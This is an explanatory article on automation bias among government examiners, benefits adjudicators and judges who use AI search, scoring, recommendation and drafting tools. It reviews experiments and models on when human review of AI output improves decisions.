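# Automation bias when government examiners and adjudicators use AI tools

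## What automation bias is and how officials use AI tools

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without adequate checking, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and later in medicine and other fields where people use decision software. Government is a more recent setting, where patent examiners, benefits officers, asylum caseworkers and judges now use AI tools that search records, score cases, recommend outcomes or draft text. A person remains formally responsible for each decision and must make or approve it, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. Conti and Romeo (2025) note in a review of automation bias in AI-assisted work that full automation is often impractical in high-stakes fields such as justice and healthcare. Agencies therefore keep a human reviewer and rely on that person to catch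 the tool's mistakes.

The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a caseworker refuses a valid claim because the software recommended refusal. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not point to it, as when the software does not list a medical report that would have settled the claim and the caseworker never opens it.

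### The flight-simulator experiment

Both errors appear in an aviation psychology experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the procedure in its first study, which matches the published one in design and error rates. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with their aircraft's symbol while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The trials contained 100 such events.

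Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed what to do. The experimenters made it display nothing on six events and a wrong instruction on six others. They warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. The students could therefore find the right answer by checking the gauges and the map on the same screen.

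Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid displayed a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. In a follow-up study in the same report, Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no significant difference in errors of omission.

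Professional pilots did no better in some simulations. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, yet nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

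The aid also improved students' overall performance, which accounts of the experiment tend to leave out. The published abstract stresses that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That was true on the twelve events where the aid failed, by about 11.8 correct responses to 5.6. On the other 88 events, the aided students gave 83.0 correct responses and the unaided students 71.9. Over all 100 events, the aided group did better despite automation bias, by 88.7 to 83.7. Missing a gauge in a laboratory does no harm, but whether such a tool is worth using elsewhere depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

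### Why people follow a reliable aid

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and proposed a model based on attention that covers both automation bias and complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual work competes with the automated work for their attention. Because their attention is limited, people give it to whatever seems to need it. When an aid has been right for hours, they trust it more and check it less, so they are not looking for a failure when one occurs.

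The strength of the bias depends on workload, time pressure and who is accountable for the task, according to the summary in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). The bias also tends to be stronger when an aid gives a specific instruction than when it only supports the person's own analysis.

Office work fits the model imperfectly because a caseworker reading a file is not also doing a second task, such as steering with a joystick. But automation bias doesn't require divided attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that also found it in single-task work, such as reading scans for signs of cancer.

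Exaggerated faith in the machine only partly explains automation bias. The students in Skitka's study estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it into error. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI.

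Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees the evidence and follows the aid anyway. If an agency puts the original record one click away, that may help officials who would not otherwise look at it, but it will do little for those who look and still defer to the tool.

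A rival view holds that much of this behaviour is reasoned rather than careless. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that reliance on a computer often results from complex reasoning under uncertainty, and varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. Someone who cannot tell what an ambiguous record shows has good reason to give weight to a tool that is usually right. Most officials are in this position because they have only a file that supports more than one reading, whereas Skitka's students lacked this reason because they knew that their gauges were infallible.

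For this reason, Jovchevski and colleagues include contrary evidence in their definition of automation bias. A person who follows a wrong instruction when nothing available contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. They also exclude errors that arise because an employer set an unreasonable workload. The distinction does not help the person whose claim fails, but it changes the remedy, because an official without time to check needs fewer cases and would not benefit from being told to be vigilant.

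The opposite error is under-reliance, in which officials reject or ignore correct output and make worse decisions as a result. Parasuraman and Riley called it "disuse" in 1997. Later research on algorithm aversion, which Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss, found that people who had seen an algorithm err often discounted its advice, even when it demonstrably outperformed human judgment. Teaching officials to distrust their tools can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

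### What the officials decide

A patent examiner decides whether an invention merits a patent. In the United States, the invention must be of an eligible kind, new, non-obvious and clearly described. To test whether it is new and non-obvious, the examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents and publications). Examiners get an average of 20 hours per application, and the search can take about half of that, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The allowance varies with seniority and subject. A junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for an application for a fishing lure, more than double what the most senior examiner would get. In most of GAO's focus groups, examiners acknowledged that they often do not complete a thorough search in the time they have.

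Supervisors and a separate quality office can correct an examiner's errors by reviewing samples of the work, and applicants or competitors can take a decision to the patent office's appeal board or to the federal courts. GAO found that the supervisors' reviews probably overstate quality, in part because supervisors need not pick the work at random and can leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. According to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap*, supervisors must now review every formal decision letter that examiners send, and examiners must meet 100% of their production goals, up from 95%. A refused applicant has an obvious reason to appeal, but a wrongly granted patent stands until somebody decides that challenging it is worth the cost.

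A benefits adjudicator decides whether a person qualifies for a payment. For US disability benefits, the main question is whether a medical condition keeps the claimant from working, which the adjudicator must decide from a file of medical and employment records. A claimant who disagrees with the decision can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the Social Security Administration (SSA), and can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and a federal court. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) reports that since 2007 the SSA has expected each of these judges to issue 500 to 700 decisions or dismissals a year, or two to three every working day. Federal Times' *Set up to fail* (2021) reports that 81% of the judges met the expectation in 2019 and 18% in 2020, and that nearly 90% of those GAO asked called it too high.

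In testimony to Congress that criticised the agency's emphasis on numbers, Frye reported that officials wanted judges to spend no more than two and a half hours on a case. Staff attorneys had eight hours to draft a denial for the judge's review. Judges in this system have therefore long approved text that someone else wrote. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Factors Related to Decreased Administrative Law Judge Productivity* (2017) describes the decision writers whom hearing offices employ to do this drafting. A judge can at least ask a human writer why a draft omits a piece of evidence, and expect the writer to remember.

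A criminal court judge at a bail hearing decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what conditions. The judge weighs the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, and some courts supply a risk score, which is a statistical estimate of that chance. The hearing may last only minutes. Either side can usually ask for the order to be reconsidered, or take it to a higher court. But a mistaken detention is harder to notice than a mistaken release, because a crime committed after release is visible, while nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done.

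### Four kinds of tool

For the person who must check their output, AI tools differ mainly in what they show on screen: a ranked list, a score, a recommendation or a draft. Many products combine these. A hypothetical disability claim shows how each can mislead.

Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged back applies for benefits. Her file is 900 pages long, and most of it suggests she could manage a desk job. But in a badly scanned letter on page 612, her surgeon reports that a second operation failed and that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, which ought to win her the claim.

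A search tool gives the adjudicator a list of pages ranked by relevance to the claim. Its text recognition garbles a relevant scanned letter, so the letter comes 140th. The adjudicator reads the top thirty pages, finds them all useful, and stops. This error of omission is hard to notice, even afterwards, because nothing on the screen looks wrong and the adjudicator would have to search beyond those thirty pages to find the letter.

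A scoring tool displays a 22% chance that a claim meets the standard, based on the claimant's age, occupation and diagnosis codes. The number may be accurate, in that 22 of every 100 claimants with the same profile qualify. This claimant is one of the 22, and her doctor's letter distinguishes her from the other 78. But an adjudicator who has already seen the score may take the letter for one doctor's exaggeration, so even an accurate score can mislead.

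A recommendation tool displays "deny: able to do seated work" without showing whether the case was close. Rejecting the recommendation takes more work than accepting it with a click, and may require a written justification. An adjudicator who follows the recommendation and denies the claim despite the letter in the file makes an error of commission.

A drafting tool produces four pages of reasons for a denial, in the agency's usual style and with page references. One sentence states that surgery relieved the claimant's symptoms. The reference is real, but it is to a hopeful note that a nurse wrote two days after the first operation. The draft never mentions the surgeon's letter. Checking the references will not reveal the problem, because each one is accurate. The adjudicator would have to read the file afresh, which is the work the agency bought the tool to avoid. Signing the draft after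 a quick look for typos would be rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without a review that could change it.

Under-reliance could also cause the same claim to fail. Suppose the scan was clean and the search tool listed the letter first, but the adjudicator no longer opens the tool's list because she saw it make a bad mistake last month. She goes through the file by hand and runs out of time at page 500, before she reaches the letter.

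### Why agreement is not proof of bias

An official may agree with a tool because the tool is right. Suppose a tool recommends the correct outcome in 90 of 100 claims. One adjudicator departs from it only in the ten cases where it is wrong, and so decides every claim correctly. A colleague departs from it in ten cases where it is right and accepts its ten errors, so she decides 80 claims correctly. The override rate is the share of cases in which an official departs from the tool's output. It is 10% for both adjudicators, so an auditor who counted only agreements and disagreements could not tell them apart.

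Skitka and colleagues could diagnose bias because they had planted the errors themselves and given everyone reliable gauges. Real case files seldom have a known right answer, and unaided human judgment is an unreliable substitute for one. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that in fiscal year 2010, individual disability judges allowed anywhere from 8.6% to 99.7% of claims. The office attributed the variation to many factors, most notably the judges' independence in deciding cases and differences among claimants. If a judge at either end of that range started using a recommendation tool and moved toward the average, the judge would agree with the tool more often, but the decisions could be getting better or worse. To find out which, a researcher has to know the right outcome of each case. Determining whether the tool caused the change also requires knowing what the same judge would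 have decided without it.

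## When human review improves a decision

Once a researcher knows the right outcome of each case, three numbers show whether human review helped. The tool's accuracy, a, is the share of its outputs that are correct. The keep rate, k, is the share of the tool's correct outputs that end in a correct human decision. The catch rate, c, is the share of its wrong outputs that end in a correct human decision. Final accuracy, T, adds the correct outputs that survive review to the wrong ones that the reviewer puts right:

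T = a·k + (1 − a)·c

An agency that accepted every output unread would have an accuracy of a. Review does better only if a·k + (1 − a)·c > a, and subtracting a·k from both sides gives

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − k)

In other words, the reviewer has to correct more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a tool recommends outcomes for 1,000 benefit claims and gets 950 right (a = 0.95). A reviewer who keeps 99% of the correct recommendations (k = 0.99) wrongly overturns 9.5 of them on average. If she catches 30% of the 50 errors, she adds 15 correct decisions, and final accuracy rises to 95.55%. If she catches only 10%, she adds five, and final accuracy falls to 94.55%, which is worse than the tool's accuracy alone. The break-even catch rate is 19%, because 9.5 is 19% of 50.

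That break-even rate rises steeply with the tool's accuracy, since a better tool leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

| Tool's accuracy | Break-even catch rate if the reviewer keeps 99% of correct outputs | Break-even catch rate if she keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% |
| 95% | 19% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% | Review cannot help |

Real reviewers may fall on either side of these lines. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. If every such disagreement had changed the outcome, review would have helped only with a tool less than about 81% accurate. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working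 together did improve results where the AI was no better than the people, which fits the arithmetic, because a weaker tool leaves a reviewer more errors to correct.

T weights all errors equally, but an agency may not want to. The reviewer who catches 10% of errors corrects five wrong decisions and makes 9.5 correct ones wrong, but she is still worth having if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as those she introduces. An agency should also compare T with the accuracy of officials who work without the tool, since the tool with review can be more accurate than the tool alone but less accurate than those officials.

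### What an override rate hides

The two adjudicators both had a 10% override rate but decided very different numbers of claims correctly. In a yes-or-no decision, the override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, (1 − a)·c, plus the share in which the reviewer overturns a correct output, a·(1 − k). The gain from review is the first share minus the second, so we can't tell from the override rate alone whether review improved accuracy.

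*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a tool that is right two times in three. People who override it in a third of cases could have any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which cases they override.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies in which judges frequently override risk scores, and conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They also find little evidence on when those overrides improve decisions. Without such evidence, frequent overrides do not rule out over-reliance, because judges could be rejecting good advice in some cases and accepting bad advice in others.

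### How to measure over-reliance

Many researchers define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, as does *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure it. But someone who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same answer alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares rival definitions and shows that they classify this case differently. If over-reliance is to mean harm caused by the tool, it should cover only cases where a person accepts wrong output but would have judged correctly without it.

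On that definition, a catch rate means little unless it is compared with how officials decide the same cases without the tool. Suppose the tool gets 50 cases wrong. Officials working without it would decide 30 of them correctly, but officials using it decide only 15 correctly, a catch rate of 30%. The tool has led to 15 more wrong decisions. If unaided officials would also have decided only 15 correctly, the catch rate is still 30%, but it reflects only the difficulty of the cases.

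*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people who saw an AI's two most likely answers with unaided people, on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than unaided people's, but this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison shows no net harm, even though people who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A count of accepted errors alone would suggest heavy over-reliance because it leaves out how often unaided people are wrong.

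Averages can still hide harm if a tool misleads some people and helps others. To track individual changes, some experimenters ask for a decision before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and changes it to match wrong advice. When the first answer and the advice agree, experimenters can't tell whether the person relied on the tool. Asking for a first answer also makes the task different from the work of most officials, who see the tool's output before they form a view.

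The same results can suggest that a person relied on a tool both too much and too little. The reviewer who catches 10% of errors finishes with 54.5 wrong decisions: 45 she accepted from the tool and 9.5 she introduced herself. She seems to over-rely on the tool because most of her mistakes come from following it, but she also seems to under-rely on it because she would have made only 50 mistakes by following it every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out this contradiction in published experiments in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

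Guo and colleagues look at cases where the person's own judgment and the tool's output differ. They compare how often the person sides with the tool with how often a perfectly rational person would, given the same information. Siding with the tool more often than that is over-reliance, and siding with it less often is under-reliance. Someone can also side with the tool at the right rate but in the wrong cases, and they call the resulting loss discrimination loss. Advice to trust the tool more or less will not reduce that loss. The official needs something that helps her tell which outputs are wrong, such as the page the tool missed.

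### Why catch rates may fall as tools improve

The calculations so far assume a fixed catch rate for each reviewer. The rate probably falls as the tool becomes more accurate, because errors become rarer and people often miss rare things.

The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches in which about half of the trials contained a target and searches in which 1% to 30% did, most often 2% to 5%. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence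 effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

Caruso and colleagues distinguish two possible causes: people might become worse at telling targets from other items, or they might demand more evidence before reporting a target. The meta-analysis found no significant change in people's ability to tell targets from other items, but a very large shift in the evidence they required (1.8 standard deviations). Expectations seem to cause the shift. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) report a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They held the true share of abnormal cells at 20% and varied the share among the images on which people received feedback. People missed fewer abnormal cells when the feedback images were balanced between normal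 and abnormal cells. Missed cells can become wrong labels in the training data of a later AI system.

Inattention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

If office reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors when their tool becomes more accurate, a better tool could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate, and a reviewer keeps 99% of its correct answers (k = 0.99) and catches 60% of its errors. Final accuracy is 95.1%. If the agency upgrades to a tool that is 95% accurate, and her catch rate drops to 10% while k stays the same, final accuracy falls to 94.55%.

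This drop is hypothetical and larger than the typical drop in the experiments. People who demand more evidence also raise fewer false alarms, so k should rise as c falls, which offsets some of the loss. Review remains worthwhile as long as c/(1 − k) is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 19 for a tool that is 95% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. The laboratory figures may be too high for office work. The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and officials rarely get that feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects. In addition, reading a 900-page file is a different task from finding a shape in a picture.

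### Why a second reviewer may add little

An agency might add a second reviewer to raise a low catch rate. If two reviewers each catch 30% of errors, and their successes are independent, both miss an error 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so together they catch 51%. If the second reviewer misses exactly the errors the first missed, together they still catch only 30%.

Even independent reviewers add less than the 51% figure suggests, because each can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose either reviewer's objection is enough to change the outcome, and each leaves 99% of correct recommendations unchanged (k = 0.99). In the 1,000-claim example, the second reviewer catches 10.5 more errors but spoils about 9.4 more correct recommendations, so final accuracy rises only from 95.55% to about 95.66%. A second reviewer is more useful if the two settle disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

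Two reviewers in the same office are unlikely to be fully independent. When the second reviewer sees the tool's output and a colleague's approval, she has two reasons to expect the case to be in order. Even reviewers who don't communicate may fail for the same reason. If a search tool fails to flag the surgeon's letter on page 612, anyone who relies on the tool's list will miss it.

The few relevant experiments give little reason to expect pairs to do much better than individuals. Skitka found no significant difference in omissions between pairs and people working alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together for rare targets, which did not improve detection either. The partners worked side by side in both studies, so neither tested a second reviewer who works separately from an unmarked file.

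If an official reads only the pages that an AI tool selected, her agreement adds little to what the tool has already shown. The economist Alex Moehring told MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. They may treat the tool's agreement as fresh confirmation when it comes from the same evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that accuracy improved when researchers combined independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice.

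### Deference to save time

A reviewer can reason soundly and still catch only a small share of errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check an AI draft. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and someone later loses 600 minutes to each missed error. If the draft contains an error, each early minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

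Above that threshold, the best checking time depends on the error rate. If the tool errs in 5% of drafts, the worker should check each draft for about nine minutes, which catches 83% of errors. If it errs in 1% of drafts, she should check for less than a minute, which catches 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. A better tool therefore saves time but does not improve the final work until it is good enough to go unchecked. The catch rate falls as the tool improves, as it does in the prevalence effect, but here the worker chooses the lower rate for good reason.

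A choice that is reasonable for the worker may be bad for everyone else. If she expects to bear only 60 of the 600 minutes, her threshold rises to 10%, so she has no reason to check a tool that errs in 5% of drafts. An adjudicator with a target of two or three decisions a day is in a similar position, because checking takes her own time while most of the harm from an error falls on the claimant. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks the tool errs a tenth as often as it does also checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers.

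In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua makes the related prediction that a more accurate AI can lower the combined accuracy of a recruiter and the AI. In his model, a recruiter can accept the AI's advice or make the effort to find the right answer. A more accurate AI gives more confident advice, so the recruiter makes that effort less often. To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He randomly gave some a tool that was about 85% accurate and others one that was about 75% accurate, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the better tool spent less time and effort on each application, and he reports that they judged applicants less accurately.

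The evidence on effort is more convincing than the evidence on accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right choice in 74.4% of cases with the better tool, 75.4% with the worse one and 72.3% with none. The difference was clearer in a score that also included the recruiters' confidence, but even that only just reached statistical significance. The instructions also described the better tool more favourably, so the stated accuracy may not have caused the change. Recruiters relied too little on the better tool, even though they put in less effort when using it. The tool was 85% accurate, so recruiters who were right in 74.4% of cases must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations.

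*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the same combination in an online fact-checking experiment. When the AI was confident, participants made less effort, but this did little damage to their judgment. They lost more accuracy by giving too much weight to their own opinion, and they did worse than the AI alone on those cases. In a 2026 revision, the researchers estimate that with a newer model, the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

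### Deference to avoid blame

An official may also follow a recommendation that she believes is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers more from a mistake if it went against the tool's advice. When a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge may face more criticism if the tool had recommended detention than if it had recommended release.

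A judge accepts less risk when she faces an extra penalty for a failed release that went against the tool's advice. Suppose she considers a wrongful release three times as bad as a wrongful detention. She should then detain anyone whose chance of reoffending or missing court is above 25%, because 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the extra penalty is four on the same scale, the threshold after a recommendation to detain falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. She would then detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 20% after taking the recommendation into account, although she would release him without the penalty.

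McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the penalty for a bad override grows, officials follow recommendations more and make worse decisions, because they stop acting on what only they know. In some situations, giving any recommendation produces worse decisions than giving none. The effect is greatest in uncertain cases, where officials cannot be sure that an override will turn out well. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a tool should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

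The penalty for wrongly overriding advice can depend on what the advice was. A judge who detains someone against advice to release is unlikely to face criticism, since a mistaken detention is hard to notice. The model therefore predicts that judges will follow advice to detain more closely than advice to release. In a benefits office, which advice examiners follow more closely would depend on whether managers object more to wrongful payments or wrongful denials.

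### How these accounts differ from a cognitive bias

The accounts lead to different predictions about what would change an official's behaviour. If time is the constraint, she should check more when she has fewer cases, when errors matter more to her, or when she learns that the tool errs more often than she thought. An official who fears blame may already know that the recommendation is wrong, so more time would make little difference. She should override more often if her managers stop treating a failed override as worse than any other mistake. A cognitive bias should persist even when the official has time, faces no penalty and wants to be right. She would unintentionally overlook contrary evidence or give it too little weight.

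The pilots' decision to shut down an engine after a false fire warning fits the description of a bias, since by their own account the warning was not enough to justify it. In most offices, the causes of an error will be harder to separate. McLaughlin and Spiess derive their penalty from audits and public criticism, but also from loss aversion, a psychological bias that makes people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Incentives can also reduce an error without removing its cause. In the visual search experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned larger rewards, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

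## Experiments with scores and recommendations

An experimenter can isolate the effect of advice by giving hundreds of people the same case and changing only the advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands, using a decision about public employees.

### The school-board experiments

Participants played members of a secondary school's board. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so each participant had to choose one contract not to renew. For each teacher, a table gave a short written evaluation by a human resources officer, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning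 algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that human consultants had.

The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and the one with the 4 had either the mixed evaluation or the best one, never the negative one. Anyone who dismissed her was therefore following the score over the written evidence. The scenario resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

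The first two experiments recruited members of the public, who do sit on Dutch school boards. The third recruited civil servants from national and local government.

| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm | Dismissed her when it came from human consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

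People choosing at random would have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher a third of the time. Between 77% and 89% of participants, depending on the group, instead dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation. Among citizens, the source of the score made no significant difference. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, the opposite of what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted.

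The study reported no evidence of automation bias. It tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, but someone who follows both without checking also shows automation bias. The stronger evidence against automation bias is that so few people followed the score at all.

Participants could hardly overlook the written evaluation, which was beside the score in the same small table. The experiments therefore tested for strong automation bias, in which people see the contrary evidence and defer anyway, but not for the weak form or for errors of omission. Each participant also made only one decision with an unfamiliar tool, whereas complacency develops after an aid has been right many times. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials might defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well.

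The task also had no right answer, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it. If the score really was 95% accurate, the participants who disregarded it in favor of a few lines of opinion may have been under-relying on it.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For about half of the participants, they changed the lowest-scoring teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed the answers of the 792 participants of Dutch descent.

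Of those who saw the Moroccan name, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 8.6% of those who saw the Dutch name. The evidence for a real difference is weak. The difference was significant at the usual threshold in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc justify by having predicted the direction in advance, but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). It was also no longer significant when they left out people who had not read the task properly.

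The researchers had expected an algorithm to worsen discrimination, because its apparent neutrality might give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. The results did not support this. The Moroccan name raised dismissals from 10.6% to 11.6% with the algorithm and from 6.2% to 12.9% with the consultants, though the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

The teacher with the Moroccan name also always had the lowest score. Participants may have been more willing to believe a low score for a teacher called El Amrani, or they may have been more willing to dismiss her whatever her score. A version in which she had a high score would have helped distinguish these explanations.

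### Why the civil servants differed

The effect of the name was reversed among civil servants of Dutch descent, who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher significantly less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0% of cases) than when she had the Dutch one (8.3%). The paper's abstract mentions only that selective adherence did not appear.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both of the civil servants' results to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused families, many of foreign descent, of fraud after an algorithm flagged them, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The civil servants answered the survey the next month, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

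The scandal is a plausible reason for their distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, not a significant difference. If each group received the two kinds of advice in equal numbers, the published figures imply that about 3.6% of the remaining civil servants followed the algorithm and 8.5% the consultants. This pattern fits the explanation, but so few people followed any score that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In the earlier experiments with citizens, which took place before the scandal peaked, knowing about government algorithms made no significant difference.

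The explanation is harder to test for the effect of the teacher's name, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no similar comparison. The reversal was about the same size whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants, so distrust of algorithms cannot explain it. Professional training might have made civil servants ignore the name, but it would not obviously make them favour the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as a government-owned organisation ran the survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possible but think a genuine reaction to the scandal more likely. The scandal could have caused both a genuine reaction and a wish to appear unprejudiced.

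The citizens took part before the scandal peaked and the civil servants afterwards, so comparing the two groups gives little reason to think that officials are generally less prone to selective adherence than the public.

### Predicting reoffending

Experiments on criminal risk can compare people's judgments with known outcomes, because court records show what defendants did after release. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, trained a risk model on data from American felony cases and recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. About half the participants also saw the model's risk score. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

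Green and Chen graded each estimate with the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens. Participants without the score averaged 0.756, so they did hardly better than someone who answered 50% every time. Participants with the score averaged 0.786, and the score alone would have earned 0.807. The score also reduced false alarms, meaning estimates of at least 50% for defendants who then caused no trouble, from 17.7% to 14.8%. Its own rate was 10.1%.

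The score therefore helped, but most people would have done better to copy it. On average they relied on it too little, even though they gave it more weight than their own judgment. Green and Chen measured this weight by comparing the average estimates for each defendant:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) / (score − estimate without it)

Suppose people estimate a defendant's risk at 40% without seeing the score, and people who see a score of 60% estimate it at 52%. Their estimate is higher by 12 of the 20 percentage points between 40% and 60%, so the score's influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61.

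When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimate, it influenced them more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54), but there was no such gap when it was lower. Participants also raised their estimate above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Green and Chen found that they did so in response to other details in the profiles, such as prior arrests and convictions, rather than to race directly. The score already took that record into account, so participants were in effect counting it twice. This affected Black defendants more because they had longer records on average.

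Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the score. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases, and those most confident in their own estimates tended to do worse. Twenty-five cases may be too few to judge a tool by, but officials who rarely learn how their cases turned out have even less evidence.

A more accurate risk estimate does not guarantee a better decision, because officials must also weigh other factors. In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) found that risk scores made participants more averse to risk. In decisions about government aid, this reduced the simulated aid they gave by 8.3%.

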